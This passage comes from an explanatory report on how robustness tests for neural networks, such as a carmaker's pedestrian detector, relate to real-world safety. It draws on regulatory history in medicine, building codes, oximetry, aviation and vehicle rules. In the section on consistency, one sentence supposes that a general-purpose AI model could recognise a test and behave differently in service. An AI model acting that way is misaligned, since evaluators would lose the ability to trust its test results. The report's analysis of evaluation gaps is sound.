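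This answers the example but not the whole objection. Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates to a user who knew about the masking and could remove it. He was concerned about a user who doesn't know, for instance because numbers deep inside the network have become so extreme that the computer rounds their gradients to zero. CLEVER gives no warning in that case. Weng and colleagues say that they avoid the most common form of this problem by using the scores from before the network's final step. They also say that random sampling is likely to escape small masked areas, but this likelihood is a weak basis for a safety claim.

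*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that this constant, the steepest slope of the network's output near a given input, is hard even to approximate. No known method is both fast and reliable on every ReLU network. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) reports that Jordan and Dimakis found CLEVER, a robustness score based on estimates of this slope, to be inaccurate in certain regions, even for small networks.

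The criticism applies to Part 3. ISO's draft describes CLEVER's method of estimating a local Lipschitz constant using extreme value theory, although it doesn't name CLEVER or list its paper, and the reference it gives leads to a different score. The draft advises using such scores only to compare models, but masking can distort comparisons too. Suppose the carmaker compares the original detector with a compressed version that rounds its intermediate values to run on the car's chip. If the engineer computes gradients through the rounding step itself, the compressed version could score far better while being no more robust.

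### Artificial corruption and natural change

Test scores tend to overstate accuracy on new data, even when nobody deliberately changes the conditions. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of labelled pictures, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Existing networks were significantly less accurate on the new pictures. But their ranking hardly changed, and each percentage point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to more than one point on the new one.

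For the carmaker, these results suggest that if detector A beats detector B on 10,000 photographs, it will probably also beat B on a fresh set collected in the same way. But the 97% figure may not hold even on a fresh set of clear photographs, let alone on photographs taken in fog.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to natural ones, which is the question that matters most for the test in the running example. They ran 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 test conditions. The artificial conditions included 38 corruptions, such as noise, blur and simulated fog and snow. The natural conditions used seven sets of unaltered pictures, including a rebuilt ImageNet test set, objects photographed in varied scenes, and neighbouring frames from videos. There was often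 little or no transfer, and measures of robustness to artificial changes were at most weakly predictive of robustness to natural ones.

Part of the difficulty is that a more accurate network tends to do better everywhere. Taori and colleagues give an example with two networks:

| | Standard test set | Changed test set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| Second network | 90% | 76% | 14 points |

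The first network has a much smaller drop, but the second gets more of the changed pictures right. The performance drop in ISO's draft would favour the first network. If these were pedestrian detectors, the first would miss 25% of people in the changed conditions and the second 24%, so a developer who chose by the drop would choose the one that misses more people. (It would also miss twice as many in normal conditions.)

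To separate robustness from accuracy, the researchers plotted ordinary networks' accuracy on the changed set against their accuracy on the standard set and fitted a trend. For a network with standard accuracy *a*, the trend predicts an accuracy of β(*a*) on the changed set. The network's effective robustness is its actual accuracy on the changed set minus β(*a*). However accurate it is, a network with no special robustness scores about zero.

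The trend was very strong. On four of the natural sets, standard accuracy accounted for 83% to 100% of the variation in ordinary networks' accuracy on the changed pictures. Most robustness techniques barely moved a network off this trend. Adversarial training did raise effective robustness when the researchers scored networks on the worst of several neighbouring video frames, by 6.7 points on one of the two video sets. But it also made the networks less accurate in general, and for one common design, accuracy on those worst frames was on average 8.5 points lower than without it. Only training on larger and more varied data helped across several natural changes, and not always. Three networks trained this way were 1.1 to 2.1 points above the trend on the rebuilt and similar sets, while another, trained on 300 million images, was slightly below it.

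If detectors behave like these classifiers, the carmaker may learn little about new roads from the 95% on altered photographs beyond what it learned from the 97% on clear ones. That inference is uncertain because the classifiers had to name one object among many, which is a different task from finding people, and because none of the natural sets was a collection of foggy pictures. Taori and colleagues showed that resistance to a range of artificial corruptions doesn't predict resistance to quite different natural changes, so artificial fog could still be a fair guide to real fog.

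Zheng and colleagues made this narrower comparison, between matching artificial and real conditions. They pasted patches into images with software, and also printed 30 of the patches and photographed them with a phone from up to nine metres away, at many angles and in five levels of light. Defences that did well on the pasted patches generally did well on the printed ones. The exception was a defence called PAD. Its average in the digital tests was within half a point of the best, but several defences that had scored lower in those tests overtook it in the physical trial, because it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them from the image. The digital ranking did not reveal this fault, which is about the worst possible for a pedestrian detector.

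The trial used 540 frames and one camera, so it can't show how often such surprises happen. The patches lost much of their effect with distance, and the defences did worst when the patch was within about 30 degrees of facing the camera. A driving test would need to record distance and angle, since a defence could look strong just because most of the patches were far away or turned away from the camera.

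Comparisons of artificial with real weather are less common for object detectors than for related tasks. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) provides two large benchmarks, one for segmentation and one for object detection. In segmentation, a network labels every pixel as road, person, sky and so on. The segmentation benchmark includes both artificial and real-world corruptions, so researchers can use it to check whether a network that copes with artificial weather also copes with real weather. The detection benchmark includes only artificial corruptions, so a carmaker with a pedestrian detector would have to collect its own photographs taken in fog to make the same check.

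### What a proof leaves out

Unlike the results of the tests above, a correct proof cannot be overturned by a stronger search, but its coverage is limited. Athalye and colleagues re-tested only defences without a proven guarantee, and left out two that claimed one.

A proof that a detector tolerates small pixel changes may cover only fog too thin for a driver to notice. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and an engineer proves that the detector's output stays the same when no pixel changes by more than 8/256, or about 0.03. Athalye and colleagues used this limit for several of their re-tests, and people generally can't see changes that small. The crude fog formula from the kind of proof in Part 2 mixes each pixel with a uniform grey. If the grey is 0.8 and a pixel on a pedestrian's dark coat is 0.1, then 30% fog raises that pixel to 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31. The change of 0.21 is about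 seven times the proven limit. Even 5% fog changes the pixel by 0.035, which also exceeds the limit.

The region covered by the proof also includes an enormous number of images that no weather could produce, such as a chequerboard of slightly lighter and darker pixels. A detector can fail the proof because of one of these images and still work well in fog, or pass and work very badly in fog. Passing the proof and working in fog are close to unrelated unless someone shows a link for the detector in question.

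Enlarging the guaranteed region is difficult. Randomised smoothing is one of the few methods that can give guarantees for large networks. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, takes the most common answer, and calculates how large a change would alter it. But the guaranteed regions are typically smaller than changes people can't see, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), and the method needs a lot of computation.

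Defences with mathematical guarantees may also score lower. Zheng and colleagues tested two whose guarantees hold as long as the number and size of the patches stay within stated limits. With a single patch in the scene and one widely used detector, these scored about 69, while the best defence without a guarantee scored 87. A carmaker might reasonably choose either kind, depending on whether it wants a provable minimum or as many pedestrians found as possible.

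A network's behaviour can also differ from what a proof predicts because proofs usually treat the network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when calculated from left to right, because the format isn't precise enough to keep the extra 1. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. A network adds up thousands of products for each unit, and different chips may add them in different orders, so their results may differ.

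Rounding matters if the proven margin is very small. Suppose the software proves that the detector's margin stays above 0.00001, while rounding on the car's chip can shift the scores by 0.0001 (invented figures). The detector in the car might then be unstable even though the exact function is stable. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* describes it as well known that such errors make safety-critical networks vulnerable. The proving software may also report a proof of something false if it rounds its own calculations without allowing for the error.

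ISO's draft partly addresses this by requiring developers to consider changes in the arithmetic and in the order of calculations when they assess the effect of moving a network to different hardware. The simplest safeguard for a proof is to require a margin comfortably larger than the worst rounding error on the actual chip. An assurance case that cites a proof should therefore state the smallest margin proved and the arithmetic the proof assumes, as well as the number of photographs.

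### Consistency, and whether the test looks like a test

A success rate on single pictures doesn't show how a detector's errors are spread. Suppose a detector finds 97% of pedestrians, and a tester shows it five slightly different pictures of each one. If its errors fall at random, it will find about 86% of the pedestrians (0.97⁵) in all five pictures. If it always misses the same 3%, it will find 97% in all five.

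Braking is affected differently when a detector's misses are scattered across many pedestrians than when they are concentrated on a few. A detector normally gives the same output for the same picture, but no two camera pictures are quite the same, so its output can change between frames. If the car brakes only after the detector has found a pedestrian in several consecutive frames, scattered misses could delay braking for many pedestrians, while concentrated misses would leave a few pedestrians undetected in every frame. The two faults need different remedies, and a developer can distinguish them by testing short sequences of frames and reporting how many pedestrians the detector found in all, some or none of the frames.

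A score can also mislead if the system responds to something that distinguishes the test from real use. A general-purpose AI model, for example, could recognise a test and behave differently than it would in service. The developer of a pedestrian detector can create a similar gap by accident, by training it on images from the same fog software that the test uses. The detector may then learn the peculiarities of that software, such as uniformly thick fog, and do well on the test without coping any better with real fog. The tester can check for this with little effort by also testing the detector on images from a second fog program, written by someone else and not used in training, and comparing the two scores.

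## How have industries relied on standard tests that were not yet proven?

The carmaker's problem is older than neural networks. Companies have sold drugs, building materials and medical devices based on tests that nobody had checked against real outcomes. In several cases someone later checked the test, and the record shows how wrong it was and what limited the damage.

### Heart drugs that did well on the wrong measure

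After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. In the late 1960s, doctors suspected these beats could lead to a lethal rhythm, so they began to suppress them with drugs. An electrocardiogram can count the beats within a day, whereas a trial that counts deaths needs hundreds of patients and many months. The count became a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about. According to *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*, hospitals treated the beats for two decades without empirical evidence.

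The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats also reduce deaths. An earlier pilot with 500 patients had been too small to show any effect on deaths, according to the trial registry entry that Veeva reproduces, so a US public health institute paid for a full trial. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient and enrolled only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed, so the treatment had already passed the surrogate test in the people being compared. Some then received encainide or flecainide and the others a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, against 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), as NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported.

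The electrocardiogram had counted the beats correctly, but the warrant that suppressing them would prevent deaths was wrong, and the drugs caused extra deaths. A stricter pass mark would not have helped, because the drugs already suppressed the beats well.

*Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a smaller trial of a related drug, lorcainide, in which 9 of 48 patients on the drug died within six weeks, against 1 of 47 on placebo. Among the patients whom researchers could still measure at that point, 2 of 24 on lorcainide had severe rhythm problems, against 13 of 34 on placebo. The investigators called the drug effective against arrhythmia and noted that they had not designed the study to evaluate survival. But a measure taken only from survivors can improve because the worst-affected patients have died. A carmaker would make the same mistake if it judged its detector only on journeys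 that ended safely.

Flecainide is still on the market, with a boxed warning and a narrower role. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* describes a good safety record in carefully selected patients whose rhythm problems start elsewhere in the heart and who have no detectable structural heart disease. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since become too cautious, applying CAST's result to heart conditions the trial didn't study. Extending an unfavorable result to new conditions also requires justification.

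### Accelerated approval

Patients with a fatal disease can't always wait for a trial that counts deaths. During the AIDS epidemic, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created accelerated approval and issued rules for it in 1992. A company may sell a drug for a serious disease based on the drug's effect on a surrogate measure that is reasonably likely to predict benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails or never happens.

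Relying on tests that were not yet proven worked well for HIV drugs. The FDA approved early drugs because they raised immune cell counts, and later ones because they lowered the amount of virus in the blood. Trials later linked lasting suppression of the virus to less illness and fewer deaths, and the FDA came to accept such suppression as grounds for full approval.

FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011 because a trial had found fewer births before 37 weeks, a result used as a proxy for healthier babies. In 2019 the confirmatory trial found no benefit for premature births or babies' health. The company contested withdrawal, and FDA did not withdraw the drug until April 2023. A law passed in late 2022 lets FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants this kind of approval.

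### Foam in the fire tunnel

American building codes have long relied on the Steiner tunnel to rate how fast flame spreads over a material. A technician fixes a long strip of the material to the tunnel's ceiling, lights a gas burner at one end and watches the flame for ten minutes. Cement board scores 0 and red oak scores 100.

The test suited wood and similar boards, but foamed plastics behave differently. Some foams melt and drip off the ceiling, away from the flame, so they score low. Foam on the walls of a real room can also trap heat, making the fire grow much faster than the score would indicate. Manufacturers still used results from the tunnel and from smaller tests to advertise foams as "non-burning" or "self-extinguishing".

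In 1973 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, brought a complaint against foam manufacturers, their trade association and ASTM, the body that published the tests. Under a settlement the following year, manufacturers stopped using the disputed advertising terms, warned earlier buyers and paid for research into how foams burn. Building codes kept the tunnel test but came to require a protective layer, such as plasterboard, over most indoor foam insulation unless the product passed a larger test, such as a fire in the corner of a full-size room.

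The tunnel test had worked reasonably well for the materials its designers had in mind, but it went wrong when industry applied it to a new kind of material. Robustness tests carry a similar risk because researchers developed many of them on image classifiers, and a carmaker would apply them to a pedestrian detector.

### Pulse oximeters and skin tone

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger, shines red and infrared light through it and estimates how much of the blood's haemoglobin is carrying oxygen. To test one, researchers have healthy volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen and compare each reading with a blood sample taken at the same moment. The standard measure of accuracy, A_rms, is the square root of the average squared difference between the readings and the blood values.

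FDA's nonbinding *Pulse Oximeters* (2013) recommended testing with at least ten volunteers and 200 pairs of measurements. At least two volunteers, or 15% if that was more, should have dark skin. For a typical finger clip, the A_rms should be no more than 3 percentage points.

Squaring the errors removes their sign, and for a patient the sign matters a great deal. A reading that is too low causes a false alarm, while one that is too high hides a lack of oxygen. Suppose an oximeter reads 0.75 points too low on average for people with light skin and 0.75 points too high for people with dark skin, with random scatter of 2.5 points (one standard deviation) in both groups. A_rms is 2.6 for each group, so the device passes. Now take patients whose true level is 92%, and who have instructions to seek help if the reading is 94% or lower. If the scatter follows a bell curve, the oximeter will wrongly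 reassure about 14% of those with light skin and 31% of those with dark skin. (The figures are invented.)

In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five fingertip models on 903 patients in English intensive care units. The National Health Service had supplied these models for home use during the pandemic. The researchers measured each patient's skin tone with an instrument. At the same true oxygen level, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for dark skin than for light skin. When the true level was 92% or lower, the oximeters read above 94% in 1% to 27% of cases for light skin and 8% to 62% for dark skin, depending on the model. The root-mean-square error (A_rms) showed no consistent pattern by skin tone. The patients were critically ill, and poor circulation can worsen the bias, so the rates at home may differ.

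The first reports of the problem date back nearly 40 years, according to a commentary by Lipnick and colleagues described in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. FDA's recommendation on volunteers with dark skin did little to fix it. Sleep Review reports that only 25% of the summaries FDA has published since 2016 for newly cleared oximeters mention race, ethnicity or skin colour. This isn't a compliance rate, because a summary can leave out tests that the manufacturer did run. Still, Healio's *Diversity in pulse oximeter clearance summaries increases after 2013 FDA guidance* (2025) quotes the researchers behind the count as concluding that it showed "the limits of voluntary compliance".

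Meanwhile, doctors were using pulse oximeter readings for more purposes. Sleep clinics use drops in blood oxygen to judge how severe a patient's sleep apnoea is. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that this method picked up roughly 20% fewer breathing events in Black participants than in white participants.

The rules are now changing. ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), the new edition of the international standard for oximeters, requires more volunteers with a wider range of skin tones, lowers the maximum allowed A_rms and requires manufacturers to determine how the average error varies with skin pigmentation. FDA's draft *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) recommends at least 150 volunteers and 3,000 pairs of measurements. It also recommends that the average error differ by less than 1.5 points between skin-tone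 groups at oxygen levels above 85%.

Martin and colleagues point out that 1.5 points is at the upper end of the differences they found, which were enough to cause many missed cases. Manufacturers would have to show with statistical confidence that they were under the limit, so in practice the true difference would need to be somewhat smaller. But even if the gap in the invented example were only one point, split evenly around zero, the oximeter would give falsely reassuring readings for 16% of one group and 27% of the other.

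FDA has not moved quickly to update its oximeter recommendations. Its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* left oximeters off both priority lists and listed them as "Under Construction". In April 2026, FDA still marked the document as a draft, not for implementation, and the 2013 recommendations remained in place.

A better measure doesn't guarantee a reliable verdict. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) tested 34 oximeters, mostly judging them on groups of 24 volunteers:

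| Criteria | Oximeters that passed |
|---|---|
| ISO's 2017 standard | 28 of 34 |
| FDA's 2013 guidance | 22 of 34 |
| ISO's revision, as anticipated | 21 of 34 |
| FDA's revision, as anticipated | 1 of 34 |

Only one device passed, partly because the groups were small. More passed when the groups were larger. Only 11 of the 34 devices read higher for dark skin across the full range of oxygen levels. More worryingly, 18 of the 34 could pass or fail depending on which volunteers the researchers included, so the test isn't yet reproducible or predictive.

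### A crash test that held up

IIHS, the American body whose pedestrian-braking tests were discussed earlier, began rating cars for side impacts in 2003. In the original test, a wheeled barrier shaped like the front of an SUV struck the driver's side at 31 miles per hour, and dummies inside recorded the forces on their heads and bodies. The test used one speed and one angle, but real crashes vary in both.

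In 2011 IIHS researchers compared the ratings with deaths on the road. When another vehicle hit the driver's side, drivers of cars with the best rating were about 70% less likely to die than drivers of cars with the worst. The researchers adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the car's type and weight. They included only cars with side airbags, so the difference was not due to some cars lacking them. Careful drivers may still prefer highly rated cars, but the effect would have to be very large to explain the whole difference.

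The comparison was possible because American authorities record every fatal crash on public roads, whatever the car's rating. There is no equivalent record for oximeter errors, because when someone at home gets a falsely high reading, there is usually no blood sample to check it against.

### Why use an immature test at all?

Industries have relied on unproven standard tests partly because a common test makes products comparable. Nobody could have ranked 34 oximeters, or related car ratings to deaths, if every manufacturer had invented its own test. A common test also sets a minimum standard, and 12 of the 34 oximeters failed even the lenient 2013 limit. Finally, when results accumulate in one format, people can later check the test against outcomes, provided those are recorded too.

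The danger of relying on an unproven test is false confidence. Doctors who trusted the electrocardiogram had little reason to ask for a trial like CAST, and buyers who read that a foam was "self-extinguishing" had little reason to cover it with plasterboard.

Manufacturers may also design products specifically to pass the test. In 2012 IIHS introduced a frontal test in which only the driver's-side corner of the car hits a barrier. Four years later it ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had the top rating for the driver's side. Only one did well enough to earn that rating on the passenger's side. Similarly, a detector trained on the same fog software that the test uses would do better on the test than in other fog.

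### What limited the damage

Five practices recur in these cases. They limit how much depends on a test while nobody knows whether it is predictive, but they don't make the test more predictive.

| Device | Where it was present | Where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower claim | Side-impact ratings, which describe one kind of crash | Foam sold as "self-extinguishing" |
| Extra margin | Plasterboard over foam, after the settlement | Foam before the settlement |
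| Limited use | Flecainide after CAST | Oximeters, which spread from hospitals to homes and sleep clinics |
| Dated duty to produce evidence | Accelerated approval, though the dates can slip | Oximeters under the 2013 guidance |
| Power to withdraw | Accelerated approval | Foam already inside walls |

Extra margin is probably the easiest safeguard to misuse. It helps when a test gives noisy or somewhat optimistic results, but not when the test measures the wrong thing, as in CAST. A carmaker that tightens its tolerance from three points to one therefore gains little if artificial fog is unlike real fog. Plasterboard was a better kind of margin because it protected people even if the flame-spread score was meaningless.

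A carmaker could switch the braking aid off in fog until it has evidence from real fog, though drivers would lose any benefit it offered there. Withdrawal is also easier for software than for foam, since the maker can often disable a feature remotely. A duty to produce evidence works best with a deadline and a prompt consequence for failure. Otherwise a product can stay on sale, as Makena did for four years after a failed trial. FDA is considering a similar trade-off for generative AI devices, accepting more uncertainty before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards, according to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026).

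The five devices do not neatly separate the successes from the failures. The HIV drugs succeeded and Makena failed, though both came through the same programme with the same duties. The side-impact ratings succeeded with little more than a narrow claim, and no regulator had to approve a car based on them. For both the HIV drugs and the crash ratings, researchers could observe the outcome and compare it with the test.

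Six cases are too few to establish even that. They are also famous, and an unproven test that worked for decades attracts little attention, so failures are probably overrepresented. The argument for the five devices therefore rests less on the tally than on how each one works. For example, a narrow claim exposes fewer people to a mistake, and a deadline makes someone more likely to find it.

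## What do regulators accept for learned components today?

Regulators already apply some of these practices to learned components. A robustness test alone is not sufficient for approval under any of the rules below, and most leave the developer to choose the test and its pass mark. They differ in what other evidence the developer must supply and what the developer must do once the product is in use.

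### Aviation: binding objectives without an agreed method

Aviation law sets safety requirements, and regulators publish means of compliance, which are methods they accept for showing that a design meets a requirement. An applicant may propose a different method but must convince the regulator that it works. For conventional software, the usual method is to trace the code to documented requirements and test the code against each one. This method works badly for a neural network because engineers can't trace its weights to individual requirements.

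When existing rules don't adequately cover a novel design feature, the regulator can write an extra requirement for it, called a special condition. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) did this for neural networks in small aeroplanes. Its special condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), requires applicants to meet every applicable objective in a concept paper, a guidance document that EASA had published four months earlier. The concept paper had no legal force until the special condition made it binding on the projects concerned. EASA marked the special condition as having no accompanying means of compliance, and the concept paper describes the methods it suggests only as "anticipated" means of compliance.

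EASA published a second issue of the concept paper in March 2024. It distinguishes stability, which concerns small fluctuations such as sensor noise, from robustness in adverse conditions such as snow and fog. If the pedestrian detector were an aircraft component, its developer would have to do roughly the following:

- Before training, choose measures of stability and robustness and set acceptable levels for them. For stability, the perturbations should be representative of the operational domain.
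- Analyse the stability of the training process itself, for example by replacing some photographs or starting from different random weights, and seeing how much the resulting network changes.
- Test the trained network's stability across the whole domain, then its robustness in bad weather, on out-of-domain inputs and against adversarial ones.
- Repeat the performance, stability and robustness tests on the version that will run on the product's own hardware.

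The developer also has to cover every pair of domain attributes when measuring performance. If the domain has ten attributes, such as lighting and rainfall, with three settings each, there are 59,049 combinations of all ten but only 405 pairs of settings from different attributes, and a single test scene covers 45 of those pairs. Testing pairs is manageable, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as darkness, rain and a reflective jacket.

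EASA is stricter than ISO about some of the data. It says the test set should ideally consist of real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate, so a developer who tested only with artificial fog would need to justify that choice. EASA also warns that if a poor result sends the developer back to change the data or the training, the old test set may no longer be valid and the developer may need a new one. This guards against a network that passes only because its developer has gradually fitted it to the test over repeated attempts.

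As under ISO's draft, applicants set their own acceptable levels, but EASA ties them to the safety assessment of the whole system. The developer should choose measures from which it can estimate the probability of each relevant type of failure, and the resulting risk should be no higher than that of an equivalent conventional system. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that the framework gives only limited guidance on translating assumptions about operation into evidence about the network. A developer could therefore meet each objective and still have trouble explaining why the test conditions match the flying conditions.

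EASA limits the risk from this uncertainty by restricting where applicants may use learned components. Aviation grades software by the harm its failure could cause, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). EASA will not initially accept learned components at levels A or B. Its reasons are that there is little operating experience with its guidance and that some of the harder objectives have no means of compliance at those levels. It also doesn't accept components that keep learning in service.

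### A guarantee that is too weak to use

In one of its objectives, EASA asks for a numerical guarantee about a network's performance on new data. ISO's robustness tests do not provide one. This guarantee, called a generalisation bound, is a limit that the generalisation gap will stay below with a stated probability. The generalisation gap is the difference between the network's error rate during development and its error rate in operation.

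EASA's example uses the VC dimension, *d*, which measures how flexible a type of network is. It is the largest number of examples for which such a network could learn every possible assignment of labels, including nonsensical ones. With *n* training examples, and a probability δ that the bound fails, the formula is:

gap < √( (*d* × ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *n* )

The bound tightens with more data and loosens with a more flexible network. Suppose *d* is one million, which is modest for a modern network, the developer has ten million training photographs, and δ is 5%. The bound is then 0.55. If the detector missed 1% of pedestrians in training, the developer could guarantee only that it would miss fewer than 56% of new ones. Reducing the gap to one percentage point would take about 125 billion photographs.

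EASA acknowledges that generalization bounds for neural networks are often too large to be useful without an unreasonable amount of data. In the meantime, it suggests calculating bounds from a separate test set. These bounds don't depend on how flexible the model is, but they require a large test set. Both kinds of bound hold only if the data and the operating conditions come from the same distribution, so a bound calculated from photographs of sunny cities doesn't apply to cars driving in foggy valleys.

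### How mature are the methods?

The EU funded the Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project to find workable means of compliance. It ran from May 2022 to May 2024 on a budget of about €1.5 million. The partners were the French testing laboratory LNE, Airbus Protect and Numalis, a company that sells software for checking neural networks. They tried methods on a speech recogniser for air traffic control, a collision-avoidance system for drones and a network that looks for dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft.

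The project's slides, hosted by EASA (2024), report that developers often fail to address whether their data are complete and representative, and that tools for checking this are notably lacking. EASA's own list of candidate methods includes some basic ones, such as plotting the dataset in two or three dimensions and looking for gaps. Such a plot might reveal that a dataset contains no night scenes, but is unlikely to show that the artificial fog looks wrong.

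For robustness, the MLEAP project drew on the ISO/IEC 24029 series. EASA calls formal methods promising but notes that they seem limited to local evaluations. Numalis, which led the robustness work, also describes itself as an editor of the ISO/IEC standard on AI robustness. It brought relevant expertise, but the two efforts overlap, so agreement between MLEAP and the standards does not independently confirm that the methods work.

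A joint working group of the standards bodies EUROCAE (Europe) and SAE (United States) has been writing ED-324/ARP6983, a development standard for aviation AI. EASA intends to draw on it for means of compliance. If regulators accept the finished standard, applicants will have a common procedure to follow.

### From special conditions to general rules

EASA now wants to replace its project-by-project approach with general regulation. On 10 November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the amount of assurance would depend on how much authority the system has and how badly its failure would affect safety. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses by September.

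The proposal is one step in EASA's plan for this rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which also lists general means of compliance and changes to the rules for each part of aviation. A second proposal will connect the general framework to those existing rules.

In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to operations in which the human user may not be present. The guidance is therefore expanding faster than experience with simpler systems.

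In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) lists robustness testing as one part of AI assurance, alongside defined requirements, data controls, performance monitoring and a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment. It suggests that authorities ask applicants how their evidence connects to that assessment. A robustness score would be weak evidence if the applicant could not show that connection.

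### Has anyone certified a neural-network traffic detector?

The leading candidate is PilotEye, a camera system that looks for other aircraft, including gliders and drones that don't broadcast their position, and alerts the pilot. The Swiss company Daedalean supplies the neural network, and the American manufacturer Avidyne builds the avionics. Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes* reports that Avidyne applied in December 2021 for a certificate from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and that EASA was reviewing the application at the same time.

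The project avoids the hardest cases. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025) gives its target as level C, below the levels that EASA excludes. PilotEye supplements existing traffic-avoidance systems, so if it fails to alert pilots, they still have those systems and the view from the window. Daedalean's chief executive explained to Scerri (2025), in *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*, that the company also freezes the network after checking it on a separate dataset. He was aiming for certification by the end of that year.

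Regulators do not seem to have certified any safety-critical AI for civil aviation yet. AOPA, the American pilots' association, wrote in October 2025 that none had been certified. EASA's AI programme manager then said a certificate might come early in 2026, according to a background note in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, but there was no public sign of one by September 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, from July 2026, describes the FAA and EASA as still developing guidance and names no certified product. EASA's September conference paper describes AI assistance for aircrew as something the industry is exploring.

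Nearly five years is a long time for a system that only advises the pilot. Robustness testing may not explain the delay, since the companies also had new hardware to certify and the regulators were writing their guidance as they went. But the most closely examined attempt so far has not shown what evidence regulators will accept as sufficient.

### Road vehicles: the test becomes part of the safety case

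In June 2026, the UN forum adopted two global regulations for automated driving, UN Regulation 185 for countries in the 1958 agreement and Global Technical Regulation 26 for those in the 1998 agreement. Both centre on a safety case and set no pass mark for an individual neural network, so a robustness test on a pedestrian detector would be one piece of evidence in a much larger argument about the vehicle's safety.

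According to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026), auditors must also examine the manufacturer's safety management over the system's whole life. The manufacturer must demonstrate the system's performance in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. After release, the manufacturer must monitor and report performance continuously, and the vehicle must record safety-relevant data.

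The manufacturer must also show that its test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria. This comes closer to requiring a warrant than anything in ISO's draft on statistical tests. A manufacturer that relies on simulated fog would have to report how the vehicle performed in the simulation and justify trusting it. The requirement's effect will depend largely on how strictly authorities apply the criteria, which they have no experience doing yet.

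The braking aid in the running example comes under an older rule, UN Regulation 152. In its pedestrian test, a complete car approaches a dummy on a dry, well-lit track. Unlike a test on altered photographs, this tests the camera, the network and the brakes together. But the regulation sets no separate robustness test for the network, and a car could pass without being tested in fog or darkness. The carmaker's 95% on altered photographs would not formally count towards this approval, though it would matter to the company's own safety process, and perhaps in court if something went wrong.

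王 (2026), in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg*, reports that Chinese and American experts are jointly leading a new project for an international standard on automotive AI safety. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, says that existing standards offer only general principles and that the new one should set measurable targets. He gives a limit of one failure per 10,000 operating hours for automated driving, which engineers would then divide among the AI subsystems in different scenarios.

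To divide such a limit among subsystems, engineers need to know how often each one has to work. Suppose they allow pedestrian detection half of the total, or one failure per 20,000 hours. If the vehicle has to brake for a pedestrian once every 100 hours, that makes 200 encounters, and the detector may fail in at most 0.5% of them. If it has to brake once every 10 hours, the limit falls to 0.05%. (These figures are invented, apart from Li's limit.) A standard could fix the hourly limit, but the tolerable miss rate would still depend on the operational profile, so a taxi in a city centre would need a much better detector than a lorry on a motorway.

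The project has only just started, and Li's description doesn't define a failure. A late warning and a fatal collision shouldn't count the same. Still, the project is trying to supply the numbers that ISO/PAS 8800 treats as already established.

### The EU AI Act: a robustness duty that came before the standards

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lives. The Act doesn't define an appropriate level or explain how to measure one, and there was no agreed test for robustness when lawmakers passed it. The same article requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with bodies such as metrology institutes.

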